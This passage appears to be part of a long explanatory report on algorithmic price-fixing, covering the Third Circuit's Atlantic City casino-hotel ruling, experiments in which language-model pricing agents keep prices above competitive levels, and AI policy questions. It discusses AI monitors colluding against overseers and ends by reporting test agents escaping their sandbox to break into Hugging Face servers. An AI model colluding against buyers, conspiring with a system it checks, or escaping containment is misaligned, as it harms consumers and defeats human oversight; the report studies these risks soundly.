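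Hard Rock is also the exception to the pattern. Its rates showed no clear trend, and its occupancy mostly rose. The Third Circuit mentioned this only in a footnote. Perhaps a new hotel fills up gradually whatever it charges, in which case the exception means little. But Hard Rock could not have adopted the software before 2018, so it must have been among the last of the hotels to do so. The guests date the conspiracy from the time when all the hotels were using the software, so it is awkward for their case that the hotel whose arrival completed the group did not behave like the others.

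The hotels argued that sign-ups spread over 14 years could not count as parallel conduct. They cited *Burtch v. Milberg Factors*, a 2011 case in which the same court had rejected a conspiracy claim against several lenders whose decisions were a few months apart. The court answered that those lenders had also made different decisions, with some refusing the plaintiff credit and others increasing it. It added that the guests claimed the hotels were all using the software from 2018 and that their prices then moved together, not that the conspiracy began when the hotels bought the software.

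This leaves open why hotels that had used Rainmaker for years would start to collude in 2018. The court suggested in a footnote that AI tools adapt to new data, so collusion might become possible only when more competitors contribute data or the technology improves. That is a reasonable account of what the software could do, but it offers less support for an agreement, because a hotel that signed up for an ordinary forecasting tool in 2004 did not agree to fix prices merely because the tool improved. The guests would have to show that the hotel later understood what the software could now do and kept using it on that basis.

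### The plus factors

The court then considered the three kinds of plus factor. For motive, the guests pointed to the years after the 2008 recession, when Atlantic City's casino-hotels had heavy debts and little cash. They also argued that the market suits collusion because it has few sellers, high barriers to entry and no good substitutes. Almost any company would like to charge more, so this evidence shows little. The Third Circuit acknowledged that in a market with few sellers, evidence of motive and of conduct against self-interest may show only that the sellers watch one another.

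The court gave more weight to conduct against self-interest, because these hotels also run casinos. An ordinary hotel that cuts its rate to fill a room gains only the price of the room, but a casino-hotel also gains whatever the guest loses at the tables. According to the guests, Atlantic City's hotels had for years kept rooms cheap for this reason. When occupancy fell, at least some of them should have cut their rates. Instead, they kept to the software's recommendations, which the court thought would make sense only if each hotel knew the others would not undercut it. This supported an inference of collusion, and the court added that "we can think of no other explanation".

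### Other explanations

Another possible explanation is tacit collusion, which is legal. Two pages before the remark in the same opinion, the judges describe how it can keep sellers in a concentrated market from undercutting each other. Casino profits make undercutting more tempting, but tacit collusion is still possible.

The hotels may also have been charging too little before. A hotel that fills 100 rooms at $100 collects $10,000 a night. If it raises its rate to $130 and keeps 92 of its guests, it collects $11,960. The hotel comes out ahead unless the eight lost guests would have brought in an average of more than $245 each from the casino and restaurants, and people who come only because the room is cheap may not gamble that much. A program that tracked demand well could find the higher rate without competitors' data. But the number of guests who leave may depend on whether the hotel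 across the street has raised its rates too.

A third possibility is that the casino business was changing. Gambling fell from about 72% of the industry's revenue in the 2017 annual report from New Jersey's casino regulator to about 55% in the 2019 report, while rooms rose from 11% to about 19%. The court used these figures to illustrate how much casino-hotels depend on gambling, but they also help the hotels' case, because a resort that earns a smaller share of its revenue from gambling has less reason to sell rooms cheaply to attract gamblers.

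The revenue figures should probably not help anyone much. If room revenue rose by 22% and its share of total revenue went from 11% to 19%, total revenue must have fallen by about 29% (1.22 × 11/19 = 0.706). That is hard to believe in a period when a large new resort opened. The reports may count revenue in different ways, or cover different hotels from the guests' figures.

The court's remark was therefore too strong, though its decision does not depend on it. At this stage the guests did not have to rule out every innocent explanation, only to allege something that ordinary tacit collusion would not explain. They could point to the data the hotels allegedly shared, since a hotel that merely follows its competitors' public rates has no need to tell them how many of its own rooms are empty.

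### Shared data as evidence of agreement

The data came under the remaining plus factor, evidence of a traditional conspiracy. The guests also listed industry events where the hotels could have conspired, publications from which each hotel could learn that the others used Cendyn, and the sudden departure from cheap rooms. Industry events prove little, as the text-messaging case showed. The guests needed the publications because a hotel can rely on its competitors to follow the same program only if it knows that they use it.

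The guests alleged that each hotel understood that its recommended rates came from everyone's confidential data, and that the other hotels knew this too. The Third Circuit inferred from this a common plan to charge the recommended rates, with each hotel confident that the others would not undercut it. Exchanging information is not illegal in itself, but the judges thought companies rarely have a legitimate reason to let competitors benefit from sensitive information in the circumstances the guests described. They also cited a 2011 article by former Federal Trade Commission chairman William Kovacic and others, which calls some transfers of information between competitors a "super plus factor".

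Judge Crenshaw had reasoned in much the same way about landlords in the Tennessee rent case, and the argument has the same weakness here, since hotels might share their figures simply to get better forecasts. The guests respond to this by pointing to the 90% acceptance rate and to what they say Cendyn told the hotels about higher rates and price wars.

### Why the guests need not explain the algorithm

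Judge Williams had wanted more detail on how the program passed information from one hotel to another. The Third Circuit thought this would require the guests to explain Cendyn's confidential software before they could see any of it. If complaints had to include those details, a vendor could block most suits by keeping its code secret.

The whole case depends on the claim that the software uses one hotel's private figures to recommend another's rate. The hotels have a fair concern that, if this claim is wrong, they will have gone through years of expensive discovery over a product that any of them could lawfully buy. The judge in the California suit against Yardi rejected a similar claim.

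The Atlantic City guests alleged that Rainmaker pools hotels' confidential data, but the Las Vegas guests did not. The answer should be the same in both cities unless Cendyn sets up the software differently in each. No court has determined whether Rainmaker pools the data, though an engineer with access to the code could probably find out fairly quickly. The Third Circuit judges said they were drawing no conclusions about how the software works, and that the guests would face a higher burden of proof at the next stage.

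### The right to say no

The hotels mainly argued that they still set their own rates. They told the court there is nothing wrong with several businesses separately choosing the same service, as Law360's *Karen Cornish-Adebiyi, et al v. Caesars Entertainment Inc, et al* reports. Nobody disputes that each hotel could reject a recommended rate.

The Third Circuit replied with a rule from the 1940s that "[p]rices are fixed when they are agreed upon", whether or not the conspirators always stick to them. It conceded that the claim might well fail if the hotels had routinely departed from the recommendations, but a 90% acceptance rate and the obstacles to overriding suggested that they had not.

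Crenshaw had treated a similar rejection rate among RealPage's clients as a reason not to apply the per se rule. The percentage alone cannot settle whether the hotels had an agreement, because a hotel that thinks the advice is good will follow it 90% of the time without having agreed to anything. What the hotels did the other 10% of the time would be more useful evidence. If they mainly cut rates on quiet nights, when they were competing hardest for guests, an agreement is unlikely. If they mostly raised rates, or overrode the program only when it had missed a concert or a snowstorm, the guests' account looks better. Software normally records such changes, so discovery should show which they did.

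### Spreadsheets and surveys

The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that supported the hotels, asked the judges where liability would stop. It asked whether petrol stations would break the law if they all used Excel spreadsheets with the same pricing formulas, and whether the same would apply to retailers that buy the same market research firm's pricing surveys or manufacturers that set production levels with the same forecasting software.

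The Third Circuit called the caution behind these questions "well taken" but thought the questions oversimplified the case. As the guests described it, Rainmaker collected confidential figures from most of the market and sent a price back to each hotel, which a spreadsheet does not do for the petrol stations in a town. The guests also said that the hotels' systems adopted these prices automatically, while each hotel felt sure that the others would not undercut it.

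This reasoning settles the question for the spreadsheets. The surveys are harder because a market research firm may well build them from figures that competitors supply in confidence. The court would then have to answer that a survey leaves each retailer to choose its own price, whereas Rainmaker recommended one that the hotels nearly always charged. The forecasting software could be treated either way, depending on whose data it uses and whether it recommends how much each manufacturer should produce. The opinion offers no test for such cases beyond the combination of facts before the court.

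The answer also shows how limited the ruling is. If all the hotels in a town bought the same program, and it used only public rates and applied the same rule to every customer, the resulting alignment could raise rates for everyone. Under the court's reasoning, however, that program looks more like the spreadsheet than like Rainmaker.

### Whether the two appeals courts disagree

Lawyers disagreed about this within days. Arnold & Porter called the rulings "largely reconcilable" and listed what separated the complaints.

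| | Las Vegas | Atlantic City |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claim on appeal | Each hotel's licence with Cendyn restrained trade | The hotels agreed with each other, through Cendyn |
| Confidential data | No allegation that Cendyn used it for competitors | Cendyn used it to recommend competitors' rates |
| Following the recommendations | No allegation that hotels had to | About 90% accepted, with obstacles to overriding |
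| Result | Dismissal affirmed | Dismissal reversed |

Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels* that the decision may conflict with the Las Vegas ruling and might lead to review by the US Supreme Court, which often takes cases to resolve disagreements between appeals courts.

Arnold & Porter has the stronger legal argument here. The Ninth Circuit never ruled on a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, because the guests in that case had dropped the claim, and its footnote anticipated the allegation that the Atlantic City guests made. Paul, Weiss' *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Claims Against Casino-Hotels* accordingly treats the July decision as the first in which an appeals court directly considered what a complaint about such a conspiracy must contain.

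The Third Circuit's decision conflicts more with the Nevada trial court's ruling than with the Ninth Circuit's. Judge Williams took her reasoning about the missing rim from the Nevada trial court, and the Third Circuit rejected it. No appeals court reviewed that reasoning in the Las Vegas case, so a trial judge in Nevada or California could still follow it. The two appeals courts also differ in emphasis. The Ninth Circuit reasoned that the licence did not restrain a hotel because the hotel was free to reject a rate. The Third Circuit gave that freedom little weight because the hotels seldom used it.

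Neither decision binds trial courts in other parts of the country. Covington's *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Lawsuit* (2026) notes that several of those courts had dismissed suits over pricing software before July 2026. The latest of these suits involving the travel industry was *Segal v. Amadeus IT Group*, which a federal court in Illinois dismissed on 31 March 2026, before the Third Circuit issued its opinion.

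The hotels had until 27 October 2026, 90 days after the July decision, to ask the US Supreme Court to review it, unless they obtained an extension or first sought a rehearing. Neither request appears to have been reported. A&O Shearman's *Third Circuit Reverses Dismissal Of Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Atlantic City Casino-Hotels* (2026), dated 1 September, records only that the case went back to the trial court. Even if asked, the Supreme Court may prefer to wait until discovery has shown what Rainmaker does.

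### What the judges had read

The opinion cites much more of the debate over pricing algorithms than the rent rulings do. Several of the works it relies on appear in earlier sections.

| Work | What the court used it for |
| --- | --- |
| Ohlhausen's 2017 speech | Using an algorithm is not wrong in itself; the "guy named Bob" test |
| The OECD's 2017 report on algorithms and collusion | How programs learn, including by trial and error |
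| Brown and MacKay | What a pricing algorithm is; how software can overcome obstacles to collusion |
| MacKay and Weinstein | How common such software is; the concern that it raises prices |
| Harrington | How pricing programs use data to suggest prices |
| Miklós-Thal and Tucker | Contrary evidence that better forecasts make undercutting more tempting |

The Third Circuit cites Brown and MacKay for the idea that algorithms can close the gaps in communication and monitoring that used to hinder collusion. They are a slightly odd choice, because their main result, like the harm that MacKay and Weinstein described, involves no collusion. The judges used both works as background on what software can do to prices, and took the evidence of an agreement from the complaint.

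They cited neither the Q-learning simulations nor the study of German petrol stations. They did cite a later article on companies that sell repricing software, which Giacomo Calzolari, one of the economists who ran the simulations, wrote with Philip Hanspach. The omissions make sense because the guests, like the renters, had to prove an agreement. Too much emphasis on programs that learn to collude by themselves might even have helped the hotels, who could have argued that the software colluded without them.

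The opinion's most general statement about what AI can do is that it lets competitors coordinate prices "without ever communicating with each other". The judges relied for this on a brief that the American Antitrust Institute filed in support of the guests, although published experiments on the subject existed. Their choice of source did not affect the outcome, because they were deciding only whether the complaint was plausible.

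Ohlhausen's speech had more influence than any of the research. The court quoted her whole test at the end of its opinion. The judges concluded that if Cendyn's program was in effect collecting the hotels' confidential information and using it to suggest rates to each, the guests had raised a plausible inference of collusion, even though the hub was software called "Rainmaker" rather than a person like the "Bob" in Ohlhausen's test.

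The comparison is somewhat persuasive, but it assumes facts that the parties dispute. Bob is a problem because he knows everyone's secrets and everyone does what he says. Cendyn can still argue that its program keeps each hotel's figures separate, or that the hotels set their own prices.

The judges also acknowledged some researchers' warning that existing antitrust law may not be ready for future technology. They did not dispute it, but answered that the law's goal since 1890 has been to preserve what an earlier case called "independent centers of decision-making", and the guests had described a market in which a single program made the decisions for most of the hotels. If each hotel instead trained its own program on its own data, the hotels would still be deciding independently, but the rates might be just as high.

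## Experiments with language models that set prices, 2024 to 2026

Q-learning programs typically need hundreds of thousands of periods to learn, and a program trained against one rival has to relearn part of its strategy when it faces a different one. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, avoid both problems because they are already trained on huge amounts of text, and a seller can use one in almost any market by giving it a page of plain instructions. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested whether these models would also keep prices high. In their experiments, two sellers that both used GPT-4 charged well above the competitive price by the end of 300 periods, which is about ten months if prices change daily.

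### What the models saw and remembered

Fish and colleagues reused the two-seller market of Calvano and colleagues, in which each unit costs the seller 1, the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price is about 1.93. In each period they sent the model a separate request for each seller. Each request included the seller's goal, its cost and a price above which nobody would buy. It also listed both sellers' prices and the seller's own sales and profit for up to 100 past periods.

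GPT-4 keeps no memory between requests, so each request also included two short notes, "plans" and "insights", that the model had written for that seller in the previous period. The model replied with its reasoning, new versions of both notes and a price. The instructions did not include the demand formula, reveal that the rival was also a program, or suggest cooperating or retaliating. The sellers could not message each other.

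Before this experiment, the researchers had each of five models set prices as a monopolist. Only GPT-4 reliably found the most profitable price. Claude 2.1 abandoned two of its three runs, in one case refusing to give advice that could "manipulate prices or take advantage of consumers". In a later test, GPT-4 found the monopoly price in all 12 runs with the notes, but in only 6 of 12 when the researchers erased both notes after every period.

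### Two wordings, two price levels

Fish and colleagues tested two versions of the instructions, running each 21 times. Both made long-run profit the top priority. One added that the model should not "take actions which undermine profitability". The other encouraged risky experiments and mentioned that charging less than a competitor usually increases sales.

Both versions led to prices above the competitive level. With the wording about undercutting, the average price over the last 50 periods was 1.69, roughly halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices. Prices were substantially higher with the wording about profitability, and the sellers' combined profit was close to a monopolist's. The difference did not come from new information, since models given either set of instructions answered yes every time the researchers asked whether a lower price usually sells more.

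Instructing the models to prefer early profit to later profit made almost no difference to prices, even though tacit collusion depends on valuing the future. The average price was 1.685, and the models' plans mentioned price wars 1.7 times as often as before. Perhaps any mention of the future, even to play it down, leads the model to write more about it.

In February 2026 the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's flagship model, using the wording about profitability. The average price was 1.79, and profits were about 43% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. The much more capable model still set prices above the competitive level, although it earned less than GPT-4 had.

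### What the models wrote about price wars

Fish and colleagues also searched the models' plans for an explanation. Of 88,419 sentences, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were about avoiding one, according to an automatic measure of meaning. To test whether such sentences affected prices, the researchers returned to an early period of a finished run, replaced the model's plan with a warning about price wars, and had the model choose a price again. The price rose by 0.039 on average with the warning and fell by 0.038 with a plan to undercut the rival.

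The notes influence the price, but they explain only a small part of the gap between the competitive price and what the models charged. The researchers also erased the "insights" note when they replaced the plan, which may account for some of the change in price. They do not know why the models avoid price wars. One possible reason is that the training text includes research on collusion and records of antitrust cases. If so, each new lawsuit could make future models more likely to avoid price wars.

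Their other evidence of deterrence was a correlation. With the wording about profitability, when one seller's price was 10 cents lower than usual, the other's was about 1 cent lower in the next period. They considered this consistent with a system of rewards and punishments. But the punishment would be very mild, weaker than the response of a seller that maximised only its current profit. The comparison with that seller is rough because it combines results from two methods.

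### Testing for punishment

Tran and Yu tested directly for punishment in nine pricing agents, using the same forced price cuts they had used on Q-learning programs. The agents were built from language models that had received instructions but no training in pricing. Only GPT-5.2 punished the cuts. It matched a 10% cut in full, whereas a seller maximising current profit would have matched about 37% of it. Yet only two of its eight sessions reached cartel-like prices.

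They also found that the correlation can appear without punishment. They told gpt-oss-20b, a smaller OpenAI model, to consider only the current period, so that it had no reason to punish its rival. Its prices still showed the correlation with the rival's earlier prices that Fish and colleagues had measured. The written notes were unreliable too, because some of the other models wrote about price wars or retaliation in up to 16% of their responses but never retaliated.

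Some of the high prices seem to reflect the models' tendency to choose familiar-looking numbers as much as their response to the market. When Tran and Yu multiplied every amount of money by ten, which should not affect how competitive a market is, six of seven agents moved closer to the competitive price or further from it.

In another experiment, researchers trained one version of a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, against a rival that always copied its last price, and another version against a rival that kept undercutting it. Each version then played against a copy of itself. Both pairs charged about twice their cost and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit, so an authority that looked only at prices could not tell them apart. In the pair trained against the copying rival, neither seller reacted to a 10% price cut, and the cut was profitable. In the pair trained against the undercutting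 rival, the other seller matched the cut, which made it unprofitable in four of nine training runs.

Tran and Yu's results cast doubt on the explanation that language models reach high prices by deterring each other. The results do not overturn the finding that the models can reach high prices, because the test with GPT-5.2 was small, its sessions were shorter than the original ones, and Tran and Yu did not test GPT-4.

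### Sellers that differ

Competing companies may give their pricing agents different goals, data or models. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied these differences one at a time, using a version of DeepSeek-R1, an open-source reasoning model. Two identical agents, both told to value future profit, settled at an average price of 1.80, which was 22% above the competitive price. This markup fell to 10% when one agent's goal was current profit alone, and to 7% when one agent had no access to its rival's past prices.

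The price never settled when a language model competed against a Q-learning program that had trained beforehand. It ended 2% above the competitive level if the Q-learning program had stopped learning and 8% above if it was still learning. A difference in size between two language models had almost no effect. When a larger and a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1 competed, the larger one set the price, the smaller one followed, and they ended 21% above the competitive level.

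Keppo and colleagues repeated some of these tests with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and again found that differences between agents lowered the price. The results were less reassuring, however, because prices stayed above the monopoly level even when the agents differed. Identical agents averaged 2.31, well above the monopoly price, while agents with different goals averaged 2.00 and those with unequal data averaged 2.09.

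They also varied the number of DeepSeek sellers, but compared prices in every market with the competitive price for two sellers. By the same demand formula, the competitive price falls as sellers are added, to about 1.37 for three, 1.33 for four and 1.31 for five. Their percentages therefore understate how far prices stayed above the competitive level in markets with more than two sellers. The last column corrects for this.

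| Sellers | Average price | Increase as reported | Increase over that market's own competitive price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two | 1.80 | 22% | 22% |
| Three | 2.00 | 36% | 46% |
| Four | 1.63 | 11% | 23% |
| Five | 1.51 | 3% | 15% |

With five sellers, prices did not stabilise within 1,000 periods, but they were not close to the competitive level. With three, the sellers charged 2.00, exactly the monopoly price for a market of that size. This may only reflect a tendency to choose round numbers, since 2.00 is also twice the cost, the price that Tran and Yu's small model favoured.

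Lee tested whether it matters that competitors use models from different companies. Four sellers competed in a market where the competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. They used cheap models with little or no reasoning: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek model. Lee ran each of 11 combinations of models 20 times, with 200 periods per run. The table uses the same profit index as the Q-learning experiments (0 for competition, 1 for monopoly).

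| Models in the market | Profit index | Average price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude only | 0.79 | 1.91 |
| Gemini only | 0.72 | 2.29 |
| DeepSeek only | 0.24 | 1.51 |
| GPT only | −0.15 | 2.62 |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 |
| All four | 0.02 | 1.41 |

The index for GPT is negative because those sellers' prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that many customers bought nothing, not because the sellers competed hard. The high prices hurt the sellers as well as the customers.

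The index averaged 0.31 across all the mixed markets and 0.40 where every seller used the same model, a difference that could be due to chance. Only the market with all four models was clearly less collusive than average. No particular pairing had a statistically significant effect once Lee corrected for the number of comparisons.

Opening prices explain much of the pattern. Gemini always started at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 periods and mostly stopped, so a market that started higher tended to stay higher. After that point, when a rival newly undercut Gemini or Claude, the undercut model lowered its own price in the next period only about a fifth of the time. This looks more like a failure to compete than like punishment. In four of the Gemini-only markets, the price settled at the opening price of 3.00. The models' notes described this as a stable cooperative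 outcome, although each seller was earning less than half the competitive profit.

The model that kept prices up did not necessarily gain the most. When Gemini and DeepSeek shared a market, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79, but DeepSeek earned more. A rule that held the price leader responsible would therefore not cover the company that benefited most.

Lee's results conflict less with those of Keppo and colleagues than the two studies' conclusions suggest. Keppo and colleagues found that coordination weakened most when sellers differed in their goals, their information or the kind of program they used. Lee kept all of these the same and varied only the company that made the model. *Institutional AI* (2026), a study of sellers that choose how much to produce, supports Lee's result. According to Lee, it paired GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the mixed pairs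 colluded about as much as the identical ones. Buying from different AI companies is therefore weak protection against collusion if the sellers otherwise set up their agents in the same way.

### The same kind of model, set up differently

How a company connects a model to its prices may matter as much as which model it buys. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied sellers with identical products, a setting in which competition should push prices nearly to cost. Most standard learning programs reached that level, although those that learned only from their own profits took between 100,000 and 10 million periods.

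Language models kept prices high in this market when they received the full list of past prices, including their rival's, and chose a price every period. In another set-up, the models received only a summary of their own past results. Every 25 periods they assigned a probability to each possible price, and a simple program drew the prices from those probabilities. Two sellers using this method moved towards the competitive price. The method also needs far fewer requests to the model, so sellers of cheap goods might choose it just to save money.

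When sellers used different set-ups, one sometimes held a high price while the other regularly undercut it, and both prices stayed above cost. Bichler and colleagues conclude that an authority would have to examine how a company uses the model, as well as the model and its instructions. They also found that sellers have a reason to adopt language models, which earned more than standard learning programs because they adapted faster. This advantage mostly disappeared against programs that also learned from the rival's prices.

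### Attempts to bring prices down

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the original experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and tried three remedies. The first was a warning in the instructions that someone was monitoring the market. The second was a penalty subtracted from each seller's profit. The simulation calculated it by multiplying the running total of how much the seller had overcharged by a probability of detection, which depended on how far prices were above the competitive level. The models saw only the reduced profit and did not know the rule. The third remedy was a new competitor that set random prices around 1.47.

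| Remedy | Price with the wording about profitability | Price with the wording about undercutting | Competitive price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.73 | 1.40 | 1.47 |
| Warning | 1.58 | 1.45 | 1.47 |
| Penalty | 1.51 | 1.43 | 1.47 |
| New competitor | 1.33 | 1.29 | 1.38 |

These results are preliminary because each figure comes from only seven runs. The new competitor lowered prices most, but a regulator cannot easily create one. The penalty is closer to ordinary enforcement, but the regulator has to know the competitive price. The simulation can calculate it from the demand formula, whereas in a real market the parties could argue about it for years. The penalty would also need a legal basis, since tacit collusion is generally lawful.

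Studies disagree about whether telling the models not to collude works. When Keppo and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini that instruction, most prices fell to about 1.04, barely above cost and far below the competitive level. At that price a seller earns about a tenth of the competitive profit, so few companies would keep the instruction voluntarily, and an authority would have trouble checking that they had. Lee reports that in *Institutional AI*, a written ban did not reduce collusion but outside enforcement did. Both studies included GPT-5-mini, so the choice of model alone does not explain the disagreement. The type of market and the exact wording of the instruction may both matter.

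### Use by companies, and the law

Some companies already use generative AI in pricing. Fish and colleagues list Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace. Keppo and colleagues note that Delta announced it was using the technology to set some of its domestic fares. They also describe Project Vend, in which the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude set prices in a small real shop. Bichler and colleagues report that some vendors offer designs for agents that prepare price changes for a person to approve.

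These examples show that language models have been used in real pricing, but not that competing companies' agents have together kept prices high. Keppo and colleagues say such systems are too new to have produced much public data. Companies also have a legal reason not to share it. Fish and colleagues cite 2023 advice from the law firm Winston & Strawn not to disclose anything about pricing tools, because regulators might treat the disclosure as a message to competitors.

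The lawsuits over rents, hotel rooms and Amazon's Project Nessie concern a shared vendor or a strategy that people allegedly designed. None of them is based on coordination between separate language-model agents, but officials have begun to address that possibility. Keppo and colleagues quote a senior Justice Department official who warned of "fully automated cartels operating without any human involvement". Fish and colleagues report that Daniel Glad said in the May 2026 speech on criminal enforcement that "'The model did it' is not compliance".

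A careful seller might still have no warning that a language model could lead it to collude. In October 2024, Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether using it to set prices would lead them to collude with other sellers, and the reply was no. Several competing shops could each get that assurance, use the model in good faith and end up charging high prices without the agreement needed to violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act.

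## The comparison with risks from advanced AI

Competition authorities spent about a decade deciding how seriously to take algorithmic pricing, and the main harm from the delay was that some buyers may have paid too much. People who work on AI policy face the same question about much larger dangers, such as AI that helps people build weapons or escapes human control, and they disagree about how much evidence governments should wait for before acting.

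### How much evidence should come first

The International AI Safety Report is a scientific review for governments by more than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its second edition, from February 2026, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks arrives slowly. A government that acts early may lock in rules that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

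The dilemma has already affected legislation. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models, partly because he thought such rules had to rest on empirical evidence.

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that a very high standard of evidence makes governments neglect certain risks, because companies choose what to disclose, some harms are much easier to measure than others, and unprecedented risks have no track record. They point out that the tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They therefore think the first AI rules should help people find and study the technology's risks. They list 15 goals for such rules, including registers of models,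 independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

Rishi Bommasani and colleagues put more emphasis on building the evidence in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science* in 2025. They want policy to reflect scientific understanding rather than hype, but they do not advise governments to wait for more evidence, because policy can itself speed up research. For example, governments can encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose more about their safety practices, and protect outside researchers who look for faults.

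The two papers overlap on much of what a government could do now. It is harder to say whether a government should also impose restrictions, such as on the release of a powerful model, before the evidence is available.

The history of pricing supports the point they agree on. Germany's register of petrol prices, meant to help drivers, later let Assad and colleagues measure the effect of pricing software. The United States had no comparable register for rent-setting software. RealPage had owned YieldStar for 20 years before ProPublica described how the software used landlords' private data. Requiring disclosure of which landlords used the software, and what data it took from them, would have imposed little burden and might have started the argument much earlier.

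Pricing also illustrates the risk of making rules too early. In 2017 the OECD considered programs that learn to collude to be the hardest problem to deal with. A ban aimed at those programs would have missed the alleged coordination between landlords, which depended on pooled data. But officials identified pooled data as a danger that same year, when Maureen Ohlhausen gave her "guy named Bob" speech. They had a fairly good theory of the harm that later reached the courts, though they did not know who was causing it.

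### Pricing as an example in AI safety research

Researchers who study risks from several AI systems acting together often use pricing as an example. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, divides these risks into three kinds. Systems with the same goal may fail to coordinate, systems with different goals may conflict, and systems may cooperate when people want them to compete or act independently. The third kind is collusion, and German petrol stations are one of the report's case studies.

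Hammond and colleagues are also concerned about collusion outside markets. Some plans for controlling advanced AI use one system to check another's work, and these plans fail if the two systems cooperate against the people relying on them. *Institutional AI*, the 2026 study of sellers that choose how much to produce, used collusion in a simulated market to test ways of governing AI agents more generally.

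Algorithmic pricing supports the claim that separate systems can produce an outcome nobody asked for. It is much weaker evidence that an AI monitor would protect the system it is checking. Two sellers both earn more when prices are high, so a program designed to maximize profit has an incentive to keep them high. A monitor has no comparable incentive to protect another system unless its training happens to create one. In the language-model experiments, some of the high prices also seem to come from a tendency to choose familiar numbers, which is a poor model for a conspiracy against human overseers.

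### What the pricing cases had in their favour

The renters could sue under an old law, the Sherman Act, so the judges had to decide only whether it covered what the landlords had allegedly done through software. Some AI risks can also be litigated under existing law. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that a rejected job applicant could sue the vendor of a screening program under existing discrimination law. Florida has sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users. According to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*, the suit's ten counts include deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, which are all legal claims that predate chatbots.

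The law helps much less with a system that might escape human control but has not yet done so. Negligence law, for instance, generally requires that someone has already been harmed. The law has a different gap for autonomous algorithmic collusion, where buyers do pay more but have no claim unless the sellers had an agreement.

Renters also had a financial reason to sue. They could show their leases, and antitrust law offered them three times their loss, which made the case worth financing for a law firm. Rejected job applicants and the families of people harmed by chatbots have claims of this kind too. A loss of control over AI could harm almost everybody, but nobody has lost anything from it yet. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that a risk of future harm is not enough by itself for a damages claim in federal court. A state can still act for its residents, so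 suits over unrealised risks will probably depend on a few attorneys general.

The most damaging evidence about RealPage came from internal documents, which the Justice Department had the legal power to demand. AI companies also keep useful records, including logs of what their agents did and wrote. But outsiders need grounds to demand them, and they may have no reason to suspect a loss of control that begins inside a company. Aviation, healthcare and industry deal with this problem through formal reporting systems. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that these systems collect near-misses as well as accidents, and predicts that incidents will become more common as people use agents more.

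Even when an AI system's records are available, they may be harder to interpret than an executive's email. The RealPage documents described the software's purpose in ordinary English, but nobody can yet reliably determine a model's aims by inspecting it.

The harm from high rents was gradual, and money could make up for it. At Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate of $25 a month, a renter who waited four years for a remedy would have overpaid by $1,200, which a court could order someone to pay back. No payment can make up for a death, and after a catastrophic loss of control there might be no working court to order one. This difference matters most for the evidence dilemma, because it determines what a government loses by waiting. Waiting three more years for better evidence may be worth the $900 it costs each renter, but with advanced AI the same wait could be too long if the evidence turns out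 to be the catastrophe itself.

Finally, economists can compare rents and petrol prices before and after a company installs pricing software. The comparison is still difficult, as the gap between $25 and the White House estimate of $70 shows, but more data can narrow the range. Researchers studying a catastrophe that has never happened have to rely on substitutes, such as tests of what a model can do or counts of smaller incidents. Those counts can mislead because a company that monitors its agents more closely will find more incidents, even if its agents behave no worse.

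| Risk | Existing law | People with a claim | Company records | Can money repair it? | Measurable harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rents set with pooled data | Antitrust law | Renters | Through a suit or government demand | Yes | Yes, roughly |
| Biased hiring software | Discrimination law | Rejected applicants | Through a suit | Mostly | Yes, in rejection rates |
| Chatbots that harm users | Consumer and injury law | Users and families | Through a suit | Not if someone dies | Partly; causes are hard to separate |
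| Separate programs that learn to keep prices high | Little, without an agreement | None under Section 1 | Only if an authority asks | Yes | Yes, if prices are public |
| Break-ins by AI agents under test | Consumer and nuisance law, so far untested | Mainly the companies attacked | Partly, so far | Usually | Only the break-ins someone detects |
| Catastrophic loss of control | Little before it happens | Nobody beforehand | Limited | No | No |

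The fourth row complicates any attempt to separate pricing from the rest of AI. As in the rent cases, the harm from self-learning programs falls on the people who pay the prices, and it can be measured. But no authority has brought a case over these programs, for lack of a legal claim.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their isolated environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

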